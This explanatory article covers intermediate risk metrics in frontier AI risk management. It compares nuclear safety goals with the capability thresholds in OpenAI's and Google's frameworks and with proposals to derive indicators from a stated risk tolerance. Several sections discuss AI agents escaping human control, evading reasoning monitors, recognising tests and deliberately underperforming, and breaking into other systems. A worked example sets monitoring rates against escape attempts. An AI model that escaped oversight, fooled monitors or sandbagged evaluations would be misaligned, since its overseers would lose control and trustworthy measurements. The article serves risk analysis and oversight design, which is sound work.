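# Intermediate risk metrics in frontier AI risk management, 2023–2026

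## What an intermediate risk metric is and where the idea comes from

An intermediate risk metric is a number or graded level that describes a condition that could lead to a catastrophe. Risk managers use it as a stand-in for the risk of the catastrophe itself. In work on advanced artificial intelligence, the conditions that researchers and companies propose to measure include a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon, the escape of an AI system from the people overseeing it, and a sharp speed-up of AI research once AI does much of the work. None of these would necessarily lead to disaster, but risk managers track them because one of them might well come before a disaster.

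They need a stand-in because no AI system has yet caused mass death or permanently taken control from humans, so they can't estimate how often this happens by counting past cases, as an insurer can with house fires. Engineers can also estimate the risk of rare failures from a design. A bridge builder who knows the strength of every girder can estimate what load would bring down a bridge that has never fallen. This method mostly doesn't work for AI either. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out that developers fit billions or trillions of variables to data instead of assembling a modern model from parts they understand, so they have no blueprint of its internal logic.

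*Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, a web page that introduces a risk assessment method for AI, also argues that tests catch harms anyone can reproduce, such as deepfakes, but that a few weeks of testing may be unable to reveal larger problems. It says assessors therefore need leading indicators and have to rely on theory and expert judgement. It acknowledges that assessors may disagree on the probabilities of unprecedented events.

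Safety engineers define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. The *end state* is the final outcome being analyzed, here a catastrophe such as mass death or permanent loss of human control. An *intermediate state* is a condition on the way there that someone can define, and perhaps measure, before the end state occurs. The *intermediate metric* is the number or level attached to that state. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act outside human control with no clear way to regain it. If it is permanent, it is an end state. If an AI agent copies itself to a rented server and runs there for a week until someone finds it and switches it off, that is only an intermediate state.

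A *risk tolerance* is the level of risk that a company, regulator or society says it will accept, ideally expressed as a probability and a severity. Touzet and colleagues leave that choice to policymakers because modelling cannot settle how much risk people should accept. A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability that triggers further safeguards or a halt. In 2025, for example, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes that threshold and many like it.

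Measures of risk are easy to confuse with measures of its sources. In *The Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) observe that risk thresholds often take the form of key risk indicators, such as the results of model evaluations. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for a source of risk, with a level at which someone must act. Touzet and colleagues argue that such indicators are not enough, because capabilities are sources of risk rather than risks themselves. In their view, a capability score should feed into a risk model, which should then estimate the likelihood and amount of harm.

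### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear regulators faced a version of this problem in the 1970s, and the system they built is the most complete example of intermediate metrics in use. Hossein Nourbakhsh describes its history in *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, published in August 2025 by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

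Before 1975, nobody had a method for quantifying the risk of a commercial nuclear reactor. Regulators chose certain severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and checked whether the reactor's design could withstand them. The 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* introduced probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into a chain of events and estimates the probability of each one. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC came under pressure to say how safe reactors had to be.

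The NRC's advisory committee proposed trial limits in 1980. Some covered what the public cares about, the risk of death to a person living near a plant and to society as a whole. Others covered "hazard states" inside the reactor. For large-scale melting of the fuel, the committee proposed a goal of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, with a separate limit on the chance of a large release of radioactivity once the fuel had melted. It separated the two steps because sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures made it doubt that anyone could show, with very high confidence, that melting was much rarer than the goal. Any further safety had to come from the barriers between a melted core and the public.

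When the Commission proposed a core-melt limit in 1982, it explained that risk assessments of reactor accidents were substantially uncertain, "especially in evaluation of accident consequences". This reasoning applies to AI with little change. Estimates become less reliable further along the chain from equipment failure to public harm, so the Commission set its proposed limit at an earlier link, where it had more confidence in the estimates. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, had reached the same figure of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year in 1981 by a different method. It wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to happen only about once in several decades across the expected population of reactors, and calculated the limit for each reactor from that goal.

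The final policy statement of August 1986 put the public first and left the core-melt number out. It has two qualitative goals. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other ways of generating electricity, without adding significantly to other societal risks. Two *quantitative health objectives* give these goals some edge:

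- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of cancer death from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer death risk from all other causes.

A later industry method, which the NRC endorsed with clarifications in 2020, turns these into annual probabilities of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for cancer death.

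The health objectives are in effect a risk tolerance for the end state, but they are awkward to use. According to EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, estimating a plant's risk against them is more complex and takes more resources than estimating how often its core would be damaged. The advisory committee therefore proposed a hierarchy of criteria in 1987, with the qualitative goals at the top, followed by the health objectives, a limit on large releases, and performance objectives for the plant. Two of the performance objectives had numbers. Core melt was to occur less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and the chance of a large release was to be less than one in ten across the whole family of core-melt scenarios. In 1990 the Commission accepted the core damage figure as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for regulations aimed at preventing accidents.

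The large-release level was harder to set. The 1986 statement included a tentative frequency of 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor per year but no definition of a large release, and NRC staff spent years trying to write one. They gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition at that frequency would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to represent. An intermediate limit can therefore also go wrong by replacing the goal with a stricter one in practice. The advisory committee had warned of this danger and asked that each lower level stay consistent with the one above it and not create new policy indirectly.

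*Large early release frequency* took its place. EPRI introduced the term in 1995, and the NRC staff defined such a release in 1997 as a significant, unmitigated one that happens before people close to the plant can effectively evacuate, so that some may suffer prompt health effects. The staff set the guideline at 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year because existing risk assessments suggested that this was what a plant needed to meet the prompt-death objective without undue conservatism.

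If a large early release happens once in 100,000 reactor-years, the tolerance for prompt death, 5 in 10 million, is met as long as an average person within a mile has no more than a 1 in 20 chance of dying promptly when the release occurs. The core damage figure of 1 in 10,000 gives the same release frequency if containment fails one time in ten.

| Measure | What it limits | Figure |
|---|---|---|
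| Safety goals (1986) | Added risk to individuals and society | No significant addition |
| Prompt-death objective (1986) | Risk to an average person within a mile | 0.1% of other accident risk, about 5 in 10 million a year |
| Cancer objective (1986) | Risk to people within ten miles | 0.1% of other cancer risk, about 2 in a million a year |
| Core damage frequency (1990) | Severe damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
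| Large early release frequency (1997) | Major release before evacuation | 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year |

How much weight these numbers carry in practice is a separate matter. The Commission wrote in 1990 that the uncertainties in risk assessment were still too large for quantitative objectives to serve as licensing standards. The advisory committee later wanted core damage frequency to become a fundamental goal, and the record of one commissioner's vote, from NRC (2000), observes that a "goal" has a higher implied status than an "objective" in the policy. The Commission declined to reissue the statement in 2001, so core damage frequency still sits below the health goals. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, describes the same habit through to the 2020s: risk metrics inform decisions without being formal requirements. When NRC staff tried to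 write the health objectives into a new licensing rule for advanced reactors, the commissioners rejected that part of the draft. (White's employer, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, had lobbied for an alternative.)

In 1983 the NRC left sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material out of its safety goals because it saw no basis for measuring those risks, so the nuclear numbers describe only accidents. Anyone who applies the method to terrorists using an AI model, or to an AI system that works against its overseers, is using it for a kind of risk that the NRC chose to handle by other means.

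### The arithmetic

The relation between an intermediate state and a catastrophe is an identity of probability theory, true whatever the numbers. Write C for the catastrophe and I for the intermediate state, both over the same period, say a year:

P(C) = P(I) × P(C given I) + P(C without I)

P(I) is the probability that the intermediate state occurs. P(C given I) is the probability of catastrophe once that state has occurred. P(C without I), the bypass, is the probability of a catastrophe that never passes through the intermediate state.

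Suppose, using invented numbers, that the intermediate state is an AI system escaping its developer's control, that this has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year, and that an escape leads to catastrophe 1 time in 100. The yearly chance of catastrophe through escape is then 1 in 100,000. This is the total risk only if the bypass, the chance of a catastrophe that involves no escape, is zero. If the bypass is 2 in 100,000 a year (from a terrorist using an obedient model, for instance), the total is 3 in 100,000, and the escape metric covers a third of it. Halving the chance of escape would then lower the total only from 3 to 2.5 in 100,000.

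Most of the difficulty comes from the conditional probability. If the chance of escape is still 1 in 1,000, but experts can only place the chance of catastrophe after an escape somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, the product ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. Measuring escapes more carefully would not narrow that hundredfold range. The NRC could narrow its equivalent figure with studies of containment buildings and evacuation, but AI has no comparable body of work. The figure can also vary, because it depends on how quickly people notice the intermediate state and what they do about it.

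Each term in the identity also implies a requirement for a good metric. The state has to be measurable, so that people can estimate P(I). It has to come early enough before the harm for people to act and lower P(C given I). And most pathways to the catastrophe have to run through it, so that the bypass stays small.

Core damage does well on all of these. Analysts can estimate its frequency from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. Containment and evacuation can still protect the public after it happens. Almost all of a reactor's radioactive material is in its fuel, so an accident that kills people off the site nearly always involves damaged fuel. The AI candidates do less well, for different reasons. Developers can test for a dangerous capability before they release a model, but a capability harms nobody until someone uses it, and the path from capability to disaster may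 be long and poorly understood. An escape is much closer to harm, but it may be rare, hard to detect, and late.

### How the idea reached AI

METR dates the first frontier safety policies to 2023, when it introduced the concept. In these policies, companies publish how they will keep the risks of their most capable models acceptable. The first appeared that September. Companies had no accident record to work from, so they based their commitments on model capabilities, which they could test. Under a typical policy, a model that reached a certain capability would get certain safeguards or stay unreleased.

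At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols of this kind, and four more joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies, nine of them with capability thresholds. The policies most often covered threats from biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

Governments adopted this approach in 2025. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities. They may add a model's propensities, risk estimates or other suitable metrics to the definitions. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has already reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Neither provision sets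 a maximum probability of catastrophe.

Nearly all of this concerned what a model could do if someone asked it to, or if it tried. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents under evaluation had broken into other organisations' systems. People who had been working from test scores now had actual incidents to count.

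## The case for judging risk by what a model can do

Developers can now count actual break-ins, but most still base their safety policies on capability thresholds. They argue that what a model can do is the most workable stand-in for the harm it might cause. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the clearest short version of this argument. The Forum is an industry body whose members in mid-2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies write the thresholds that bind them, so outsiders have reason to check the argument closely.

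The Forum compares several kinds of threshold. A compute threshold limits the computation used to train a model. It is easy to measure, but better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computation, so it can miss a small dangerous model and flag a large harmless one. The Forum would use it only as a first filter. A risk threshold limits the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. It is much closer to what the public cares about but much harder to apply. The Forum calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise" between the two.

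The Frontier Model Forum explains why risk thresholds are hard to apply to AI by comparing it with aviation. Aviation regulators can cap the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on failures and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers lack such a record, and what happens after a release also depends on people and institutions that are hard to model. Setting a threshold also requires deciding how much risk is worth accepting for the benefits, and the Forum thinks many parties should take part in that decision. The Forum's longer report, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025), adds that numerical estimates of AI risk often come from consulting experts, and that AI developers worry more than aircraft makers do about deliberate misuse.

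The Forum expects risk thresholds to offer a more direct basis for decisions if robust estimation methods are developed. Its case for capability thresholds therefore rests on the poor quality of today's risk estimates and would weaken as they improved.

Testing a model before release can reveal a dangerous ability before it does harm, which gives developers time to prepare defences against biological or cyber attacks. A company that sets a written capability threshold in advance also has less room to make up its standards when a profitable model is ready to ship.

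Another reason is that low capability limits risk without anyone having to estimate a probability. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, Google looks for the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and defines each threshold as the minimum set of capabilities a model needs to cause that harm. A model below the threshold should therefore be unable to contribute much to harm along that path, however badly it behaves and whoever uses it. This holds only if Google has thought of the path and its tests would have found the capabilities. Above the threshold, the risk could be anything from negligible to very large.

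### From threat model to safeguard

Developers begin with a threat model, an account of who could cause a catastrophe and how. Analysts can start from a disaster, such as the release of a biological weapon, and ask where AI would help, or start from a model's abilities and ask how someone might misuse them. The Forum recommends doing both. The threat model should be specific enough to test, identifying the people, the tasks, and which of those tasks they can't manage without help.

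The company then sets a threshold for the ability that would remove the obstacle and builds tests for it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes tests for biological weapons that cover five stages, from the initial idea through acquiring and growing the material to formulating and releasing it. The tests include questions about how to fix failed laboratory procedures. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with its strongest settings and the best tools available, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it.

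OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. These are scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. Slower studies can follow, such as laboratory experiments or reviews by outside experts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for complying with Californian and European rules, explains that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability but cannot establish it. For example, a model that fails a written exam on laboratory methods probably can't coach a beginner through them, but a model that passes might still be a poor coach.

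Google leaves a warning margin by setting "alert thresholds" slightly below its main ones, because a model could cross a main threshold between assessments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that test scores rise by 5 points a month and Google tests every three months. The alert must then be at least 15 points below the main threshold. If scores start rising twice as fast, that margin lasts only six weeks, and Google says it may test more often or move the alert. It may also move the alert when a model sets it off but seems far from the main threshold and the risk remains acceptable. This is sensible if the alert was badly placed, but it means that reaching the alert prompts a judgement and doesn't commit Google to new safeguards.

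OpenAI gets a margin in another way, by treating any single test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding better ways to draw abilities out of a finished model. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This is cautious, but it makes a crossing harder to interpret, because the model may have the dangerous ability or OpenAI may lack tests hard enough to show that it doesn't.

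When a model crosses a threshold, the company applies safeguards. These can be security against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), or measures such as refusals, monitoring and limits on who gets access. The company then has to decide whether the protected model is safe enough to release or train further. The Forum treats this as a separate threshold, called the acceptable development or deployment threshold. It argues that an "if-then" arrangement keeps companies from building safeguards too early or starting too late.

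### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI tracks model capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement (how far a model speeds up AI research), with two levels for each. At *High*, a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. At *Critical*, it could create a new kind of risk with no ready precedent.

In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

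In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it removes the bottlenecks on attacks, for instance by automating a complete operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It is rated Critical if, with no human involved, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a high-level goal alone. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports the company's first Critical rating, given to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports a second in November.

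OpenAI's cyber levels also matter for loss of control. A model that is good at breaking into systems and can act for long periods without direction might get around OpenAI's own sandboxes and monitoring, which OpenAI notes could compromise its ability to track every other risk. When a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model causing harm on its own initiative, before large-scale use inside the company.

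The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Version 2, from April 2025, appears to be the latest published text. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026.

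### Google's critical and tracked levels

Google calls its main thresholds *critical capability levels*. It has them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation (still exploratory) and for the automation of AI research. A model reaches the weapons level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The cyber level has the same structure. Both are broader than OpenAI's equivalents, and Google's assessors have to decide how much help is enough to reach them.

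Version 3.1, published in April 2026 and apparently still current, introduced *tracked capability levels* for harm that is significant but not severe. One of the two levels so far covers help with weapons that creates a material risk of attacks on this smaller scale. The other, *stealth and situational awareness*, directly concerns loss of control. A model reaches it when it can find out and use relevant details of its own deployment, and get around basic oversight, well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google then periodically assesses the risk, including the risk from sensitive internal uses such as building security infrastructure. If that risk is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

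This level is reached when Google can no longer argue that the model is incapable of undermining control, even if Google hasn't caught it doing so. OpenAI's governance document has three exploratory tiers for the same danger. In the second, a model can reliably evade several detection methods, including monitoring of its reasoning. In the third, monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control.

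Tracked levels also get a lighter process. Both tracked and critical levels require an assessment, but a model at a critical level also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains separate assessments against the tracked and critical levels for weapons.

### How much risk the thresholds allow

A threshold implies a risk tolerance, because it separates what a company will do without further protection from what it won't. The harms and responses assigned to each level show where the company draws these lines.

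| Threshold | Harm the company has in mind | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology | More frequent attacks by non-state groups with known agents | Strong security, and misuse safeguards before release |
| OpenAI Critical, biology | A new agent that could kill millions | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Many more attacks of existing kinds | As for biology, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
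| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Catastrophe caused by a single actor | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google critical level, weapons | "Severe" harm | Strong security, and a safety case before release |
| Google tracked level, weapons | "Significant but not severe" harm | Risk assessment before release |
| Google tracked level, stealth | Significant undermining of human control | Periodic risk assessment, including internal use |

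OpenAI will train a model with High capability if security is good enough, but won't release it without safeguards against misuse. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI also won't continue training it without adequate safeguards. The requirements rightly get stricter as the possible harm grows.

The texts are much vaguer about amounts of harm and risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs hundreds of billions of dollars. Its governance document sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI explains that the Preparedness Framework reflects its own approach and may use different definitions from the law. Google puts no number on "severe" or "significant". Neither company states a probability. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk,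 and Google's must bring it to "an acceptable level".

Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to get a model's help with a pathogen. Safeguards that stop all but 1 in 100 would let ten through every year, and safeguards that stop all but 1 in 10,000 would let one through every ten years. Either company could accept either result without breaking its written rules.

Other considerations can also affect which safeguards a company applies. Google aims for safeguards in proportion to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation", and it can accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of openly releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks. Google and OpenAI also consider what competitors have released. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must say so publicly, judge that overall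 risk won't meaningfully increase, and remain more protective than that developer.

The reasoning is that withholding help does little good when the same help is available elsewhere. The Forum acknowledges that this can lead to what it calls "risk creep". If ten successive releases each raise the risk of an attack by 5%, no single increase looks alarming, but together they raise the risk by about 63%. Measuring against a fixed baseline would reveal the total increase, but the Forum worries that it would put careful developers at a disadvantage while others pressed ahead. It leaves the problem open and holds that the acceptable balance of risk and benefit is a question for public debate.

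### What capability leaves out

Critics object that a capability score omits most of what determines harm. It doesn't measure whether a model tends to misbehave (its propensity), how well the safeguards work, or how many people and systems the model can reach. The Forum partly agrees, acknowledging that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after release. Omitting propensity is less serious for misuse, because the intention comes from a human attacker. But propensity is central to loss of control, since two models may be equally able to evade their overseers while only one ever tries.

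Developers reply that capability only determines when a closer review begins. OpenAI's review covers the likely routes to harm, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the remaining risk. Evidence about a misaligned model can include signs of deception, the strength of oversight and limits on what the model can access. Google considers the scale of a release, past incidents and the model's propensities. A model at the stealth level can pass if Google judges it very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous.

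The reply is partly fair, since neither company ignores these factors. But judging the remaining risk, like setting a risk threshold, requires knowing how many people will attempt misuse, how often the safeguards will fail, and how the model behaves when nobody is checking. The Forum's main reason for avoiding risk thresholds was that nobody can estimate such things reliably. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Capability thresholds postpone these estimates until a model is dangerous enough to need them, which was valuable while models were weak.

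More models are now reaching the point where their developers cannot rule out that they cross a capability threshold. The commentator thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that Google could not rule out various thresholds for that model. He also reports that Argon is aware of being evaluated much more often than earlier models, though the evidence on how much this matters is mixed. If a model can recognise a test and deliberately do badly, a low score no longer sets an upper limit on the risk. OpenAI plans to find a way of testing that overcomes the deception, or else to use a conservative upper bound on what the model could do. The upper bound is safer, but it means treating models as over the threshold sooner.

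OpenAI has since gone further in tying capability to safeguards. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. This would be easier to compare across companies than a judgement about novices and pathogens. But like a compute threshold, a general score doesn't reveal which dangerous abilities a model has, and developers would still need to find out at what score models start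 to evade monitoring.

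## The case for deriving indicators from a stated risk tolerance

If a company releases a model that raises the chance of someone acquiring a biological weapon by 0.01%, it has accepted that increase, even if it never set a limit on risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) use this example in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* to argue that companies should decide how much risk they will accept before they choose their capability thresholds. They call this limit a risk threshold, which here serves the same purpose as a risk tolerance. For instance, a company might require that no model raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

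In 2024 companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and rarely how likely that was. Koessler and colleagues warn that ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict if attackers have no access to the model or society has prepared its defences. Ignoring likelihood also makes thresholds hard to compare. If a company's biology threshold allows one expected death a year and its cyber threshold allows a hundred, the company could save lives by moving staff from biology to cyber. It can only see this if it estimates both risks in the same unit.

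Estimates alone would reveal the imbalance, but a company would find it harder to loosen a limit that it had set in advance, which is also the reason for setting capability thresholds. A limit on risk would also let a regulator cap the danger without prescribing safeguards, so companies could look for the cheapest ways to comply. The regulator would have to check the companies' estimates, which takes a lot of expertise.

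Those estimates are the weak point. AI has no accident record to base them on, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might attack and where society is vulnerable. A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty makes it easy to give these "an added veneer of plausibility". Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to judge separate stages of an attack, so that no one person can skew the overall estimate.

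Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. American nuclear regulators already use their safety goals in a similar way, to judge which requirements plants need. But Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that is too lax by its own estimates if the model's benefits are large or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. This restores much of the discretion that the risk threshold was meant to remove. They also propose a stricter arrangement, in which a company that exceeds the risk threshold must notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto.

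### Choosing the level

Regulators in other industries have mostly copied each other's limits. Many cap any one person's yearly risk of death at 1 in a million, but they agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in the UK, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. An AI developer looking for a precedent could defend almost any number in that range.

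Cost-benefit analysis is the main alternative. Maritime regulators worked out how much benefit should justify one death by looking at aviation, using company revenue as the measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue doesn't capture much of the value of a scientific advance. Some regulators use a range instead of a single number. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 to a member of the public is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, under a principle common in British safety law, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

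A limit can also apply to an event that may lead to harm, such as a terrorist group acquiring a weapon. Koessler and colleagues point out that the likelihood of such an event is usually easier to estimate than the likelihood of deaths, but that it is even harder to decide what likelihood to accept. This is a central difficulty for intermediate metrics, because people have some idea how bad a thousand deaths would be, while the harm from an AI system's escape depends on what happens afterward.

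### From a tolerance to a pair of indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, gives the most detailed procedure for getting from a risk tolerance to something a company can measure. It starts with a tolerance expressed as a probability and a severity per year. Where severity is hard to quantify, as it is for loss of control, the tolerance is a probability for a described scenario instead. The paper's example is a limit of 10% on the yearly chance that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. This figure is only an illustration, and a loose limit, since a 10% chance every year amounts to about a 65% chance of at least one such event over ten years.

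The company then builds a risk model, which breaks the path to harm into steps and estimates how likely each one is. Experts might agree on which hacking task an AI model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. A set of such tasks can serve as a key risk indicator, and the score has meaning outside the test because the experts chose the tasks for their effect on the risk.

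Each key risk indicator has a matching *key control indicator*, which is a measurable proxy for how well a safeguard works and must reach a set level. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60% on the hacking benchmark Cybench must have level 3 protection against theft. These two thresholds are meant to keep the yearly chance of more than $500 million in damage below 1%.

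A company that sets its risk tolerance and the level of either the risk indicator or the control indicator can derive the level of the other, and the two indicator levels together determine the tolerance. Campos and colleagues observe that few safeguards work against the worst risks, so in practice companies have to take the safeguards as given and limit capability. If a control can't reach its required level, development must stop until it can. Koessler and colleagues give less strict advice and would treat the risk estimate as one consideration among several.

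Campos and colleagues call for three kinds of control. Containment prevents theft of the model and, for loss of control, stops an AI agent from escaping. Deployment controls limit misuse and accidents, and a company could track them by counting how often users get past a model's refusals each month. Assurance processes provide evidence that a model able to cause harm won't do so, for instance by working out what its internal components do. Companies would need assurance once a model became too capable for the other controls to be enough, but in early 2025 nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gave strong guarantees for large language models.

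Some risk indicators measure conditions outside the company, such as growing use of language models by criminals, so the risk from a model can exceed the tolerance even if the model doesn't change.

### A worked pair for loss of control

The numbers in this example are invented. A company accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that one of its AI agents escapes and runs outside anyone's control. Its risk indicator is the share of escape tasks that the agent completes in tests when nobody tries to stop it. Its control indicator is the share of staged escapes that its monitoring stops. The company expects a real attempt about once in ten years.

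If the agent completes 20% of the escape tasks, the yearly chance of an escape without monitoring is 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 50. That is twenty times the tolerance, so the monitoring must stop at least 19 attempts out of 20. Higher scores or a stricter tolerance raise the requirement:

| Agent's score on escape tasks | Share monitoring must stop, if the company accepts 1 escape in 1,000 years | Share monitoring must stop, if it accepts 1 in 10,000 years |
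|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 98% | 99.8% |

The tolerance also determines when monitoring is necessary. At a score of 1%, the chance of escape without monitoring is 1 in 1,000, so the company needs controls only above that score under the looser tolerance, and above 0.1% under the stricter one. Without a tolerance, the company would have no grounds for preferring 95% to 99.5%, or for starting monitoring at 1%.

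The same calculation works in reverse. If the best monitoring the company can build stops 95% of staged escapes, it can meet the looser tolerance only with an agent that scores 20% or lower.

The rate of attempts is the least certain number here. If the agent tries to escape once a year instead of once in ten years, monitoring that stops 95% of attempts leaves a 1 in 100 chance of escape each year, ten times the tolerance. A capability test can't measure this rate, because it depends on what the agent tends to do when it has the opportunity. The calculation also assumes that monitoring works as well against a strong agent as against a weak one. An agent that is better at escaping may also be better at hiding, so the required percentages are probably too low.

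Finally, the company had to choose 1 in 1,000 as its limit on the yearly chance of an escape. That limit is right if the company would accept a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of catastrophe from escapes and thinks one escape in a hundred would end in catastrophe. If it thinks one in ten would, the limit should be 1 in 10,000. There is a separate dispute over how to divide an overall risk tolerance among several such pathways.

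### Risk tiers, and what to do without numbers

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes the result of a discussion about how a standard for AI risk might look, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held with experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. A risk tier is a category of expected harm, with the safeguards for each tier chosen in advance. In the paper's illustration, an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second might not be. A developer would place a model in a tier before training, based on forecasts of its abilities, and check again during training, before release and whenever the threat changed.

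Caputo and colleagues prefer numbers wherever possible. They think cybersecurity is the area best suited to a numerical approach, because it already has systems for reporting incidents and because AI will probably break into weak systems before well-defended ones. Small harms would then give some warning of large ones. Loss of control is much less suitable, since the possible outcomes vary so widely that its severity is hard to estimate.

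For risks of that kind, they recommend tiers built from scenarios. The top tier is the full scenario, and lower tiers are partial versions of it. For loss of control, the top tier might be an AI system running permanently outside human control, and a lower one might be a system that has disabled its monitoring and been caught. They reserve capability tiers for risks where even scenarios don't work. This reverses the usual practice, since companies have mostly started from capability tiers.

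Every tier would have a safety buffer to keep borderline models from being placed in a lower one. The buffer would grow with measurement error and the severity of the tier. Caputo and colleagues would let companies choose their own mix of safeguards as long as the total risk came down far enough, but they see a case for regulators mandating some measures regardless of cost, such as security against theft of a model's weights. If attackers can remove the safeguards, an extremely capable model may belong in the unacceptable tier despite them.

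They agree with Koessler and colleagues and with the SaferAI group that governments and the public should decide how much risk is acceptable. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the groups share members. Three of the SaferAI authors and Jonas Schuett, who wrote the 2024 paper with Koessler, also co-wrote *Risk Tiers*. Markus Anderljung, the other co-author of the 2024 paper, is listed as a vice-chair on the title page of the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

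### Acceptance criteria in the EU Code

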